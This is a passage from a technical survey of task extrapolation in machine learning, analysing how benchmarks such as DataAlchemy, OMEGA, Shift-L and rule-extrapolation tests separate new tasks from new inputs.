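Ousherovitch and Wang tested this on parameter values increasingly far from the training range. The table shows the ratio of an ordinary network's error to RTE's.

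| Kind of function | One step | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 164 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Cubic | 1.9 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Exponential | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Sine wave with a trend | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Triangle wave with a trend | 9.6 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

RTE did better in every case, but its advantage on quadratics was no longer large. Its error there rose from 733 with one step to 163,000 with three, while the ordinary network's error rose less than fourfold. The paper reports that RTE's error over several steps was between a half and a fifth of the ordinary network's, but in three of the ten cases it was more than half. Repeating a small change therefore extends the method's reach, but its errors grow rapidly.

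RTE also had a modest advantage on deeper compositions. The training tasks included chains of three functions, but none applied a tanh curve directly to a sine wave. On the six kinds of chain that did, RTE had an error of 12.5, compared with 16.0 for the ordinary network.

### Learning which anchor to use

If poor anchors cause many of the errors, choosing them better should help. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work on bilinear transduction largely assumed the low-rank structure. The robots in that earlier work had simple numerical inputs, so researchers could define useful differences and choose anchors by hand. It is not obvious how to do either with camera images.

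The method uses a pretrained vision network to turn images into vectors, so that subtracting one from another gives a meaningful difference. It trains a scorer to prefer anchors that lead to accurate predictions on demonstrations held out from the predictor's training. The model predicts a range of possible actions because a single prediction could average two good ways around an obstacle and cause a collision.

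In seven simulated settings, the robot succeeded with 79% of unseen goals, compared with 58% for earlier bilinear transduction and 30% for a standard method that used neither anchors nor differences. On two tasks with a real robot, the success rates were 50%, 39% and 18%, respectively. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 81% with learned anchors, 67% with anchors from the same time step in another demonstration, and 66% with random anchors. The gain from learned anchors suggests that a better search could also improve RTE, although Jung and colleagues did not test this on tasks such as parity or string functions.

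They could also estimate in advance which goals would cause trouble, because the model's predictions were worse when the difference between the new situation and its anchor was unlike the differences in training, as the coverage condition implies. The model's error on held-out demonstrations with familiar goals also helped identify which trained versions would do well on new goals, though it was not a consistent guide for the standard method.

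## Whether task and input can be told apart

Research on task extrapolation depends on distinguishing a task from its inputs, but a change of notation can remove the distinction. If we include the task descriptor θ in the input, z = (θ, x), then we can write f_θ(x) as a single function g(z), and an unseen task is just an input outside the training support.

### Making the descriptor part of the input

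For the cannon, z would contain a speed, an angle and a distance. Training never includes a z with a speed above 60, so predicting the shot at 65 is an ordinary out-of-support problem. Ousherovitch and Wang use this notation in their error bound, where a single function H*(θ, x) covers every task. In their cannon demonstration, the ordinary network received the speed, angle and distance as inputs, so it failed on an out-of-support input.

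*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes the same approach for language, where information that distinguishes two tasks is added to the input. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara. A model given only the sentence would need two rules, but adding the type of product to the input lets one rule cover both. Language models receive most of their tasks this way, as part of the prompt. The same words, such as "Sort the list", can even be the instruction in one prompt and the string to be reversed in another.

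The formula also does not always show which part is the task. For example, the hidden positions {2, 5, 9} can be written as the string 0100100010. The answer is 1 if the number of places where both this string and the input have a one is odd, and swapping the two strings never changes the answer.

So the function alone can't separate task from input. Defenders of the distinction can instead point to how a model obtains the descriptor, what happens when it gets the descriptor wrong, and which training data help.

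### When the model has to infer the task

A model often receives a set of solved examples S instead of θ. To answer, it has to work out the task from S, whereas it receives the new input x directly.

Some language models seem to separate task from input internally. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that in-context learning often compresses the examples into a single vector, which then determines how the model treats the query. However, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted combination of the examples and acts like one representative example. If so, the vector would be closer to an input than to a rule, and the separation would be less clean.

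An objector can also treat the examples as part of the input, z = (S, x), but a prompt from a new task may then still lie within the training support of z. In the earlier Bayesian example, training covered y = x and y = 2x with normally distributed noise. Such noise can take any value, so y = 2x could also have produced the examples that came from y = 5x, though with very low probability. The prompt is therefore within the training support, even though y = 5x was not a training task.

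Experiments differ in how much of the failure on new tasks comes from inferring the task. In Ousherovitch and Wang's experiment, identifying the task was not the main difficulty for the ordinary network. It failed on new quadratics even when given the true parameters. On the other four kinds of function, having the parameters changed its error by at most about 13%, and in two cases increased it.

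*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which the task can be told apart from the input. The model rotates sequences of 20 symbols to the left. One part of the network turns solved examples into a short program, written in a vocabulary learned during training, and another part executes it one token at a time. Training covered shifts of one to five places. On shifts of six to ten, accuracy was 0% with the model's first program and 99% after a search for a program that fitted the examples better. The search did not change the network's weights, so the model could already perform the new shifts, and its initial errors came from failing to identify them.

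The need for inference is therefore a real difference in some tests, but it doesn't apply when the prompt states the task outright.

### How far an error spreads

If a model misreads the task descriptor, the error affects every question about that task, whereas misreading an input affects only one answer. For example, a model that treats a speed of 65 as 60 gets the height wrong at every distance from the cannon. In other tasks some answers can still be right, since any two different parity functions agree on half of all strings.

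If most errors come from wrong descriptors, a test on 28 new parity tasks with 1,000 strings each is closer to 28 independent trials than to 28,000.

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the "context" that defines a level of a game is formally part of the state, just as θ is part of z. It differs from the rest of the state because, by definition, it cannot change within an episode (one run of the game).

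But other things stay constant besides the task. The survey's contexts include camera angles and background colours, and 29 of the 55 environments it lists vary what the agent observes, compared with 20 that vary the reward. A hospital's scanner also stays the same from one slide to the next, yet a new scanner is a standard example of covariate shift. Constancy is also little help in telling the task from the input when a user asks only one question about a task.

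### Different training data for the two failures

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested new tasks and new inputs separately and together. Each task has the form z = ax + by mod 29, the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. With a = 3, b = 5, x = 10 and y = 4, the sum is 50 and the answer is 21. The model receives x and y but has to infer a and b from up to 32 solved examples.

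There are 841 possible tasks and 841 possible inputs, and swapping (a, b) with (x, y) leaves the answer unchanged, so the function itself gives no reason for new tasks to be harder or easier than new inputs. Any difference in difficulty has to come from how the model encounters them.

Some six-layer transformers could handle new inputs on known tasks but no new tasks, while others could handle new tasks but only on inputs that had appeared in training.

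| | Inputs from training | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | Training data | Improves as training covers a larger share of the inputs |
| New tasks | Works from about 256 training tasks | Needs many tasks and a suitable share of the inputs |

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated this design. With 256 or more training tasks, their models solved new tasks on familiar inputs whether training covered 30% or 80% of the inputs. Success on new tasks with new inputs was much less reliable and depended on the share of inputs covered and the training method.

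This is the best evidence for treating task and input as separate, but it has limits. A smaller, two-layer transformer learned to handle new inputs only when it also learned to handle new tasks. The six-layer model trained on 256 tasks began to succeed on new tasks with new inputs, then got worse at them with further training. The new tasks were also fairly close to the old ones. He, Doshi and colleagues chose training tasks in groups of four that combined two values of a with two values of b, so with 256 tasks nearly every value of a and b had probably appeared in training.

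Work on linear regression also suggests that task shifts and input shifts need different remedies. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that a shift in the task distribution matters mainly when the prompt has few examples, but that the transformer it studied was still sensitive to changes in the inputs' covariance (how they vary together). *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that training on varied input distributions does not fix this kind of failure in a one-layer linear transformer, although larger nonlinear transformers were more robust in experiments.

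However, two parts of an ordinary input can also need different training data. An image classifier may need night photographs to cope with darkness and close-ups to cope with large objects, but that does not make brightness a task. Needing different data for the task and the input therefore shows that the distinction is useful, but not that θ is something other than an input.

### Two definitions of an unseen task

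Ousherovitch and Wang define an unseen task in their main text as one outside the hull of the training tasks, and in their appendix as one more than ε from every training task. These criteria can conflict, as the cannon example in the first section showed. Suppose that training on their quadratics, ax² + bx + c, had covered values of a from 0.5 to 2.5 except those between 1 and 2. With an ε of 0.1, the value 1.5 would be unseen by the distance criterion but not by the hull criterion.

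The reinforcement learning survey uses the hull as its criterion, so it classes a value in such a gap as interpolation. This is reasonable for quadratics, because with b and c fixed, the curve for a = 1.5 is halfway between the curves for 1 and 2. But being inside the hull does not make a task easy. The same reasoning fails for sin(ax), where at x = π the values a = 1 and a = 2 both give 0, but a = 1.5 gives −1.

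A hull also requires descriptors that can be averaged, and "sort" and "reverse" have no average. The appendix treats the set of descriptors as a metric space, which has distances but not necessarily averages. The survey restricts hulls to ordered quantities for this reason, but its own example of "combinatorial interpolation", which it defines as a new combination inside the hull, lies outside the hull. Training varies friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and gravity from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. The example is friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9, which add up to 1.4, while the two values add up to at least 1.5 at every point in the hull.

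The distance rule depends on the units. In Ousherovitch and Wang's polynomials, the coefficient of x⁹ is at most 2 / 5⁹, or about a millionth. A polynomial of degree 9 therefore has almost the same raw coefficients as one of degree 8 and would count as covered for any reasonable ε, even though the extra term can change the output by 2 at x = 5. Ousherovitch and Wang multiply each coefficient by the matching power of 5 before passing it to the network, and on that scale the two polynomials can be up to 2 apart.

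Changing the coordinates can move a task into the hull as well. Suppose a cannon's training shots all have a speed of 60 and cover every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, and the target is a shot with a speed of 50 at 45 degrees. The target is outside the hull of the training shots if we describe shots by speed and angle, since every training speed was 60. If we instead use horizontal and vertical speed, the same shot is at (35.4, 35.4), which is inside the hull.

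### Length and composition in the task

In Ousherovitch and Wang's "length" and "compositional" extrapolation, as noted in the first section, the novelty is in the task, not the input. The table separates the kind of novelty from whether it is in the task or the input.

| How it is new | In the input x | In the descriptor θ |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the training range | A larger x in the same function | A cannon speed of 65 |
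| Longer | Sums of 20-digit numbers | Parity with six hidden positions |
| New combination | "Jump twice" in SCAN | A sine applied to a polynomial |

Task extrapolation therefore differs from the other kinds of generalisation in where the novelty lies, in the task rather than the input, but not in its form. Even this difference depends on how the problem is described. If the prompt in the parity test lists the hidden positions, six positions make a longer prompt than five, and the test becomes an ordinary case of length generalisation. Conversely, a SCAN command such as "jump twice" is an input to a translation task, but it is also a complete instruction. Each command could therefore count as a task of its own, and the length split would then contain longer tasks.

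Changing what the model writes can also change how the problem is described. In one case, a chain of thought turned thousands of separate parity tasks into a few choices at each step.

### The Shift-L benchmark

Shift-L, a test by Macfarlane and colleagues, varies n, the number of places to shift, from 1 to 5 in training and from 6 to 10 in testing. Every sequence has 20 symbols in both. In the terms of the last table, this is a descriptor outside the training range. Macfarlane and colleagues call Shift-L a test of length generalisation, but the paper's appendix describes it more accurately as "extrapolation on a parameterised function".

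The word "length" does fit the programs the model learned. One token, number 231, shifts the sequence by one place, and another, number 476, shifts it by two. The model wrote a shift of five as three tokens and a shift of eight as six. But a shift of six needs only three two-place tokens, the same number of tokens as the shift of five, so it requires a new combination of familiar tokens.

The label matters when people compare results, because 99% accuracy on Shift-L is no evidence that a model can add longer numbers. The test never includes a position that was absent from training. A companion test, Shift-P, trains on shifts of 7 to 9 and tests shifts of 1 to 3. Macfarlane and colleagues call it primitive extraction, but like Shift-L it tests values of n outside the training range, in this case below the range rather than above it. They also use a split of DeepCoder, a set of short list-processing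 programs, that trains on programs of one to four lines and tests programs of five. In that split, "length" correctly describes the task but still not the input.

### Type of generalisation and type of shift

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on language processing and classified their 619 experiments on five axes: motivation, type of generalisation, type of data shift, source of the shift, and the stage of training or testing at which the shift occurs. Two of these axes help with the problem of treating a task as part of its input.

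The types of generalisation are compositional, structural, cross-task, cross-language, cross-domain and robustness. The main types of shift are covariate shift, label shift and full shift, in which both P(x) and P(y|x) change. "Label shift" here means the same as "concept shift" in the second section.

Suppose a model trained to judge whether sentences are positive has to judge whether they are toxic. This is cross-task generalisation with a label shift, because the same sentence can now have a different correct answer. If every prompt names the task, the shift becomes a covariate shift, or disappears if training included both tasks, but the test is still cross-task. Folding the task into the input therefore changes the type of shift but not the type of generalisation, and the objection that task and input can't be told apart is much weaker once researchers report both types. COGS, by contrast,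 combines compositional generalisation with covariate shift.

The taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues leaves open what counts as a task. They note that researchers can define "task" liberally, even treating the correct use of "any" and "ever" as a subtask of predicting text. Their category of covariate shift also does not separate changes in the input distribution within the training support from inputs outside it.

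In the taxonomy, length is one example of a property τ that researchers can use to divide data into training and test sets, not a separate type. Naming this property is often more informative than naming the kind of generalisation. For Shift-L, τ is the number of places to shift.

### A procedure for classifying a test

The following steps avoid most of these confusions.

1. Write the test as f_θ(x), and state what belongs to θ and what belongs to x. Note whether the model stores θ in its weights, reads it in the prompt or has to infer it from examples.
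2. State what stays fixed. If every x keeps the same correct answer from training to testing, the task is fixed. If some answers change, θ has changed.
3. Name the property that separates the test from the training data. Check whether its test values had zero probability in training, and specify whether "training" includes pretraining. Then say whether the novelty is a value outside the range, a greater length or a new combination.
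4. Repeat the exercise with another reasonable description, such as one that makes θ part of the input. If the classification changes, report both versions.

The table applies these steps to four tests.

| Test | Held fixed | What is new | Another description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-digit sums after 10-digit ones | Addition | Longer input | More repetitions of a known step |
| "Jump twice" in SCAN | Translation into actions | New combination in the input | New task, if each command is a task |
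| Shift-L | Sequences of 20 symbols | Larger shift in the task | New or longer program of known tokens |
| Parity with six hidden positions | 8-bit strings | More positions in the task | New combination of eight on/off switches |

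## Test beds that vary one kind of novelty at a time

Researchers need to know what the training data contained to classify a test. If they generate all of a model's training data themselves, they know exactly what it contains. They can then change one property of the test problems and attribute any drop in accuracy to that change, provided nothing else changed.

### DataAlchemy

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test bed called DataAlchemy, in which every problem is a string of letters followed by the transformations to apply. The transformation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, F1 and F2, the model has to write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

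The researchers trained transformers of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar pairs of transformations. An exact match requires both the intermediate step and the answer to be right.

| What is new | Example of training | Example of test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| The pair | F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0.01% |
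| One transformation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Both transformations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also found that fine-tuning quickly restored performance when about 0.015% of the data were of the unseen kind. That would be about 69 problems in a dataset with one problem for each of the 456,976 four-letter strings.

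They describe fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But memorising 69 answers would not supply the rest, so a model that recovers this quickly must have learned something that applies to other strings. The result is consistent with the model already having most of what it needed and lacking only the evidence to choose the right rule.

### What two transformations can show

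When F1 F1 was the missing pair, the models wrote the correct intermediate string every time and then gave the wrong answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models followed the most similar pair from training, F1 F2. The score of 0.01% supports this explanation. For a string such as ANAN, rotating the letters and shifting them give the same result, so F1 F2 and F1 F1 have the same answer. There are 26 such strings of four letters, or 0.006% of the total, so a model that always applied F1 F2 would score 0.01% after rounding.

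A model could learn this mistake from the training data because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. The rule "if F1 appears anywhere, rotate once and shift once" would be right on all three training pairs.

The model in the missing-pair test on parity succeeded at a similar challenge, but it had 112 training tasks, while DataAlchemy's models had three. For two subtasks at two steps, the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues requires about 12 random training tasks, but only four different tasks are possible. DataAlchemy therefore shows that three tasks were too few to teach these models to compose, not that they cannot learn to.

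F1 F1 is also an odd choice of task, because rotating the letters by 13 places twice returns the original string. When training contains only this pair, a model can get every final answer right by copying the string from the question. It still has to rotate the letters once for the intermediate step, but it never needs to apply F1 to the result.

In the tests with an unseen transformation, the model cannot know what the new symbol means, because training never included F2 and the prompt contains no solved examples of it. Any learner would have to guess, so a score of 0% is weak evidence about how well a model can perform new tasks.

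Models trained only on F1 F2 answered every F2 F1 problem correctly but gave the wrong intermediate step. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. By Pruthi and colleagues' standard, F2 F1 is not a new task, because both orders compute the same function.

To remove this overlap, Zhao and colleagues added F3, which reverses the string, and combined it with F2. Models trained on one order got no answers right in the other. The training data never included either transformation at the step where it appeared in the test, so the test resembles the missing position in parity more than the missing pair. Exact match was 7% when only F2 F2 was missing from training and 9% when only F3 F3 was missing. These tests again had only three training pairs, and reversing a string twice also returns the original.

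Two pretrained models did little better after fine-tuning. On a new pair, Llama-3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. The fine-tuning used about 3 million problems (24,000 steps of 128) from a few pairs, which may have taught the models to ignore alternatives they could otherwise have handled.

DataAlchemy could support a stronger test, because both the rotation and the shift can take other values. For four-letter strings, 25 rotations and three shifts give 28 transformations and 784 ordered pairs. If the parity theorem applied here, training on about 242 random pairs would be enough. But rotations and shifts give the same result in either order, and the 784 pairs compute at most 104 different functions. A good test would also need several transformations, like reversal, whose order matters.

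### Length and format in DataAlchemy

To test generalisation to new text lengths, Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings. Exact match was 100% on four-letter strings and 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered with four letters. The failures on shorter strings rule out difficulty as the explanation. Every training answer has four letters, so training does not discourage a model from always writing four.

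Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had already found that counting models trained on a single length did not generalise. DataAlchemy's results are consistent with this. Padding every problem to a fixed length did not help, but performance improved when the researchers grouped the text into segments, which exposed the model to more varied lengths.

Varying the number of steps gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, the two pretrained models scored 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.26% on three-step ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained a transformer with reinforcement learning on problems that needed one to four steps, and the model generalised to problems of up to 11 steps. That experiment used a different task and training method, so it does not isolate the effect of training on varied lengths, but it does show that transformers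 do not always fail on longer chains.

The format test inserts, deletes or replaces symbols in the question. With 5% noise, exact match fell from 100% to 32% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. But this test overlaps with the tests of length and unfamiliar symbols. Deleting a letter shortens the string, and deleting a transformation turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem. In one of the paper's examples of a format failure, the question is missing its second transformation and the model writes an answer of the wrong length. Only replacement leaves the length unchanged, and it introduces a symbol the model has never seen.

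### A bound that cannot rank kinds of novelty

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusions with a bound on the test loss. If the loss on any problem is between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · TV + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, and n is the number of training examples. The last term accounts for randomness in which examples were drawn.

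Suppose a tenth of the test problems use a new pair and the rest follow the training distribution. TV is then 0.1, so the shift adds at most 0.2B to the loss. If every test problem had zero probability in training, TV is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the maximum possible loss. The bound is uninformative once TV reaches 0.5. Because losses are never negative, a tighter proof could replace 2B with B, but the bound would still allow the maximum loss when TV is 1.

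A new pair, an unseen transformation and a fifth letter all lie outside the training support, so the total variation distance is 1 in each case, and the bound cannot be used to tell which kind of novelty is harder. It also doesn't explain why one model fails on a new combination and another succeeds, because it depends on the model only through its training loss. The extrapolation uncertainty of Cen and colleagues is more useful here because it depends on which functions a model could have learned.

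The paper's appendix also gives each problem a novelty score, with separate weights for new letters, new transformations and new compositions. It derives an exponential fall in accuracy as the score rises, but the proof assumes that each novelty multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, which is already an exponential fall. The experiments do not measure the weights, so the score does not rank the kinds of novelty by difficulty.

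### OMEGA

*OMEGA* trains and tests pretrained models on mathematics problems, so it controls only the last stage of their training. Its 40 templates generate problems, such as finding common factors or counting shapes in polygons, at graded levels of complexity. For each kind of novelty, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems and tested it on familiar and new ones.

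| What is new | Training | Test | Change in accuracy on the new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder instances | Levels 1 and 2 of a template | Higher levels | +53 points on logic puzzles, +8 on geometry |
| Combined skills | Two skills separately | Both in one problem | Little or none in most cases, +15 at best |
| Changed strategies | Problems that a familiar method solves | Problems that call for another method | Close to zero in most cases, −30 at worst |

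The gains on familiar problems were larger, at 61 points for the logic puzzles and 31 for geometry. Even on harder instances, accuracy improved only for problems slightly beyond the training levels. Accuracy on level 5 common-factor problems stayed at 3% whether training covered levels 1 and 2 or levels 1 to 4.

*OMEGA*'s test of combined skills may require more than the two skills covered in training. In one example, a model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the real roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. This divisor has no real roots, so a model that compared only the real roots of the two polynomials would wrongly conclude that they had no common factor. *OMEGA* deliberately uses problems that a model cannot solve by applying each skill in turn. A failure can therefore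 mean that the model lacked a further skill, whereas the known functions were enough to solve the nested string problems of Yuan and colleagues.

Changed strategies don't fit neatly into the division between task and input, because the method is new. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can solve by listing cases. The test problem has three different letters with n − 1 copies of each and asks for words of length n. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter. For n = 5 the answer is 240, which a patient solver could still reach by listing cases.

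A correct answer doesn't show that the model found the new method. In the one setting with a notable improvement, of 10 points, *OMEGA* found that the model was still using the familiar method on simple variants where it happened to work. The 30-point drop was on problems about the rank of a matrix. The model had solved 70% of the new problems before training, so reinforcement learning apparently strengthened a method that suited only the familiar ones.

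The original scores of leading models are now mainly of historical interest. In mid-2025, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini fell to near zero on the most complex problems. Later that year, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gave overall scores of 53.4 for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and 47.7 for Qwen 3 32B. These overall scores do not show which kind of novelty each model can handle, and much stronger models have appeared since.

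*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reduced the uncertainty about pretraining by using new programming puzzles written in an invented syntax that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed every problem in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect because every attempt earned the same reward of zero.

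The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100% after that, including on held-out puzzles from the same family. A model's failure to learn a new kind of problem can therefore be due to the reward.

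The team also repeated *OMEGA*'s three tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Reinforcement learning again helped with harder problems, and this time it also helped with combined skills, such as simulating a rotating ball in a rotating box. Problems that required a changed strategy remained the most difficult. This result is more convincing than it would be from either study alone because it appeared in both mathematics and programming.

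### Prompts that break one rule

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" already breaks the rule about order, but adding an "a" still satisfies the rule about numbers. Mészáros and colleagues call it rule extrapolation when a model keeps to one rule after the prompt has broken the other.

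The prompt has zero probability in training but uses only familiar symbols, so the test isolates out-of-support input from symbol novelty. The table shows how often models satisfied the remaining rule, in per cent. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Strings in the language | Remaining rule | Transformer, ordinary prompts | Transformer, broken prompts | LSTM, broken prompts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
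| A b, then any mix of a's and b's | Even number of a's | 39 | 45 | 86 | 50 |
| b's, then a's | Even number of a's | 16 | 7 | 100 | 50 |
| a's, then b's | Equal numbers | 100 | 66 | 38 | 15 |
| a's, then b's, then c's | Equal numbers | 100 | 19 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Nested brackets of two types | Square brackets match | 97 | 98 | 54 | 13 |
| Paired brackets of two types | Square brackets match | 100 | 98 | 100 | 13 |

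The column for ordinary prompts is needed to interpret the scores on broken ones. The transformer had not learned to count a's reliably even on ordinary prompts, so its low scores in the first two rows are not clear evidence of a failure to extrapolate. In the language with a's, b's and c's, it was perfect on ordinary prompts and scored 19% on broken ones, so the broken rule did cause the drop. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report each model's highest accuracy.

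Satisfying the remaining rule is less clearly the right answer, since training contains no prompt like "bbaab". In a small pilot study, people were better at keeping a's before b's in the part they added than at making the numbers of a's and b's equal. The test therefore measures which of several reasonable continuations a model produces. It could also count as a new task, because the model has to satisfy one rule instead of two.

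Mészáros and colleagues argue that an ideal learner should prefer simple explanations. They weight each explanation by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. An explanation that needs 10 bits therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20. No algorithm can calculate K in general, so the ideal learner is a standard for comparison and not a practical method.

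The transformer first learned to put a's before b's and only later to make their numbers equal, which the researchers took as evidence that it prefers simpler rules. This supports the idea that models learn simpler rules first, but it does not show that simplicity determines how they complete prompts that break a rule.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Predicting a planet's next position and calculating the force on it are different tasks with the same input. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used these tasks to test whether a model that could predict positions had learned the physics behind both. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999.

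The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the model the correct force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger experiment, a search for the formula that best described the fine-tuned model's predictions gave five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison learner that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from all five samples.

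Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They created 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. If the model organised orbits by these quantities, the copies would tend to give similar outputs for physically similar situations. Instead, they often gave different outputs for similar situations and similar outputs for different ones.

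The comparison with the other learner was not entirely fair, because that learner was told the planet's mass. The transformer could not have inferred it from the positions, since a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by training another model on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range. They also gave it two correct outputs from each test orbit, which helps to determine anything that stays constant along the orbit. The resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), was still wrong, so missing information about mass cannot be the whole explanation.

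Models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello nearly always chose legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Predicting the next move requires a model to distinguish between boards only when their legal moves differ. A new task may depend on other differences, which the model may not have learned.

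Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to choices in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own learned vector, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this imperfectly, and the best linear readout of position from those vectors had an R² of 0.86.

Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which made the model less sensitive to its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. The table shows how well a linear readout could recover two kinds of information from the model's internal state.

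| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two past positions, the next one is approximately 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)². The input supplies everything except the acceleration, so the model has to work that out. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits have that shape. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, so selecting the model with the lowest prediction error would have favoured a less precise representation of force.

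These results show that a transformer can represent force, but not that it can use this representation in a new task. Liu and colleagues relied on linear readouts and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. Their set-up was also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. They suggest that a model based on forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but this remains a conjecture.

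### What a failure can be attributed to

The table compares the main tests by what changes and what else could explain a failure.

| Test | Intended novelty | Other possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DataAlchemy, new pair | New combination in the task | Only three training tasks; a shortcut fits them all |
| DataAlchemy, unseen transformation | New part in the task | The prompt does not say what the symbol means |
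| DataAlchemy, five letters | Longer input | Training used a single length |
| *OMEGA*, combined skills | New combination in the task | The problem may need a third skill |
| *OMEGA*, changed strategies | New method | The familiar method may be too long to carry out without error |
| Rule extrapolation | Input outside the support | The model may prefer another reasonable continuation |
| Orbits, predicting force | New task on familiar inputs | Masses that the orbit does not reveal; the coding of positions |

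The orbit experiment comes closest to changing only the task, because the inputs keep the same form and the researchers checked whether missing masses could explain the result. Rule extrapolation comes closest to changing only the inputs, in the languages where the model was accurate on ordinary prompts.

DataAlchemy controls its training data most completely, but almost all of its scores on new kinds of problem are zero or close to it, so they cannot show whether a new combination is easier than a new length. *OMEGA*'s gains are largest on harder instances and smallest on changed strategies, but each kind of novelty is tested on different problems with different starting scores.

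The parity tests with a missing pair and a missing position remain a better example to follow for ranking two kinds of novelty, because they kept the strings and written steps the same and still gave clearly different scores.

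## Novelty tests for large models with undisclosed training data

Nobody outside the developer can check whether a task had zero probability in the training of a leading language model, because companies rarely publish the text they use for pretraining or the practice problems they use afterwards. Even full access might not settle this, because a search can show that a particular sentence is missing, but the same task can be worded in many ways and the same rule can underlie problems that look different.

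Researchers cannot search undisclosed training data for a test task, so they hold back whole groups of tasks from one stage of training, change the rules of familiar tasks, or write new tasks and keep them private. Each method makes it less likely that the model was trained on the task, but none can rule it out.

### Holding back groups of tasks

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on many tasks phrased as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced an instruction-tuned model, FLAN, and tested it on new tasks. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation and sentiment, and tested the model on groups they had left out of the tuning. Leaving out single datasets would have been a weaker test, since two sets of film reviews pose almost the same task. When they tested whether a model could tell if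 one sentence follows from another, they also left out paraphrase detection because the two tasks are so similar.

Without any solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The task groups it was tested on were missing only from its instruction tuning. It had already been pretrained on a large collection of web pages, which contain translations, reviews with star ratings, and questions with answers. The result shows that instruction tuning on some tasks helps with others, but it is weak evidence about tasks that are absent from all of a model's training.

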